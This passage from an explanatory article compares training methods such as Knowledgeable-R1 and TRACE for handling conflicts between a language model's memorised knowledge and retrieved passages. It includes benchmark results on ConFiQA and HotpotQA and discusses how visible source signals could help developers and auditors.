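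Suppose the model's memory gives the correct year, 1932, a retrieved passage gives 1937, and half of the model's sampled answers are 1932 and half are 1937. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so 1932 has an advantage of +1 and 1937 has −1. Training then makes 1932 more probable when the misprinted passage is in the prompt. If the passage is right and memory is wrong, the passage's answer has the advantage of +1 and the remembered answer has −1.

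Correct passages are useful so often that this process could teach the model to ignore its memory. Lin and colleagues prevent this by shrinking the penalty for wrong remembered answers. Their method adjusts the penalty automatically, but on ConFiQA, a set of questions with true and altered passages, the penalty quickly settled at 1% of its full size. On the questions with several altered facts, the method averaged 56.4%, compared with 56.0% for a penalty fixed at 1% and 48.1% for the full penalty. Most of the benefit on these questions therefore came from nearly removing the penalty rather than from adjusting it automatically.

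### TRACE: training on arguments between models

TRACE (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the results of debates about its training questions. The model proposes answers, a larger model criticizes them, and a third model decides when to stop, after at most five rounds. The debates produce right answers, tempting wrong answers, and cases in which the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The debates take place only before training, so they don't slow down the finished model.

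TRACE also trains the model to finish its answers, because earlier versions sometimes stopped at "Consor" instead of writing "Consort of the United Kingdom".

The next table gives average exact-match accuracy over ConFiQA's three kinds of questions. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning, used here to train the model only on prompts that include the passage:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, correct passages | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong passages | Llama-3.1-8B, correct passages | Llama-3.1-8B, wrong passages |
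|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 28.0% | 28.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% |
| Ordinary RAG | 68.8% | 10.9% | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| GRPO | 78.3% | 24.2% | 80.1% | 38.8% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% | 78.0% | 47.0% |
| TRACE | 89.6% | 41.4% | 89.3% | 46.2% |

Both methods beat ordinary RAG on both correct and wrong passages, so they avoid CDD's trade-off on this benchmark. Knowledgeable-R1 scores 1 to 2 points lower than GRPO on correct passages. Its overall accuracy would be higher than GRPO's if the share of wrong passages exceeded about 8% with Qwen or 21% with Llama. Lin and colleagues report that giving more weight in training to answers written from the passage closes the gap on correct passages and keeps most of the gain on wrong ones.

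The headline gain of 22.89 points is the average improvement over GRPO for Qwen with wrong passages, counting only questions the model could originally answer without a passage. Most of it comes from questions that need several steps, where the gains were 32 and 33 points. On single-step questions, like the one about the bridge, the gain was 3.5 points. Across all questions with wrong passages, the average improvement was about 13 points.

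TRACE's lead over Knowledgeable-R1 is less certain than it looks in the table. Huang and colleagues' scores for the other methods match Lin and colleagues' to the last decimal, so Huang's team probably reused them without repeating the experiments. Differences in training and prompts could therefore explain part of the gap.

The scoring also requires an exact match, so complete answers raise the score whichever source the model uses. TRACE's average for Qwen fell from 65.5% to 61.4% without the training on complete answers, but only to 62.8% without the debates.

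TRACE does less well when useful evidence is mixed with distracting passages. On HotpotQA, it scored 31.2% with Llama, compared with 37.1% for Knowledgeable-R1. But after similar training with debates among small models, a 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter Knowledgeable-R1 on some measures. A smaller model uses less computation per answer, and this saving could exceed the computation that many visible signals require.

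### What a visible signal adds

If a Knowledgeable-R1 assistant answers 1937, its log contains the prompt, the reply and perhaps some written reasoning. The developer can see that the passage gives 1937 but not whether the model ever learned 1932. If it did, more training might help it answer correctly despite the misprint. Otherwise, the developer needs a better source. A reliable estimate of what the model has learned would help the developer tell these cases apart without running a new experiment for every complaint.

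The same record could help an auditor. After the dispute over Air Canada's refund rule, comparing the probability of "90 days" with and without each policy page would have shown whether any page had made the false rule more likely. A trained model's average score, even a good one, gives an auditor no information about that particular reply.

A visible control also lets one model serve different users. A historian may want an archive's exact claims, including its mistakes, while a visitor wants the most reliable opening date. A developer can change CK-PLUG's setting or a written instruction for each request. Knowledgeable-R1 learns its balance between retrieved text and its own knowledge during training, so a different balance requires another training run and a second set of weights.

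It isn't clear whether visibility itself lowers accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' tests with Qwen, CK-PLUG averaged 9.2% on wrong passages, compared with 10.9% for ordinary RAG and 36.9% for Knowledgeable-R1. But CK-PLUG's results depend on its control setting, and it wasn't trained on ConFiQA. A fair test would be to train one model to choose well between retrieved passages and its own knowledge, add a visibility signal to a copy, and compare the two.

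TRACE already has much of what such a test would need. Its training examples are labeled by whether memory, the passage or both support the right answer. The finished model doesn't output these labels, but a developer could train it to. The developer would still have to check that the labels match the source the model used, because they describe only which source was right.

A developer can also audit a trained model from the outside by rescoring a sample of its answers without the passage. If the developer samples one answer in a hundred, even ContextCite's 32 scoring runs would average about a third of a run per answer across all answers. The audit would reveal patterns in how the model uses its passages, but it couldn't warn the visitor who is reading 1937 now.
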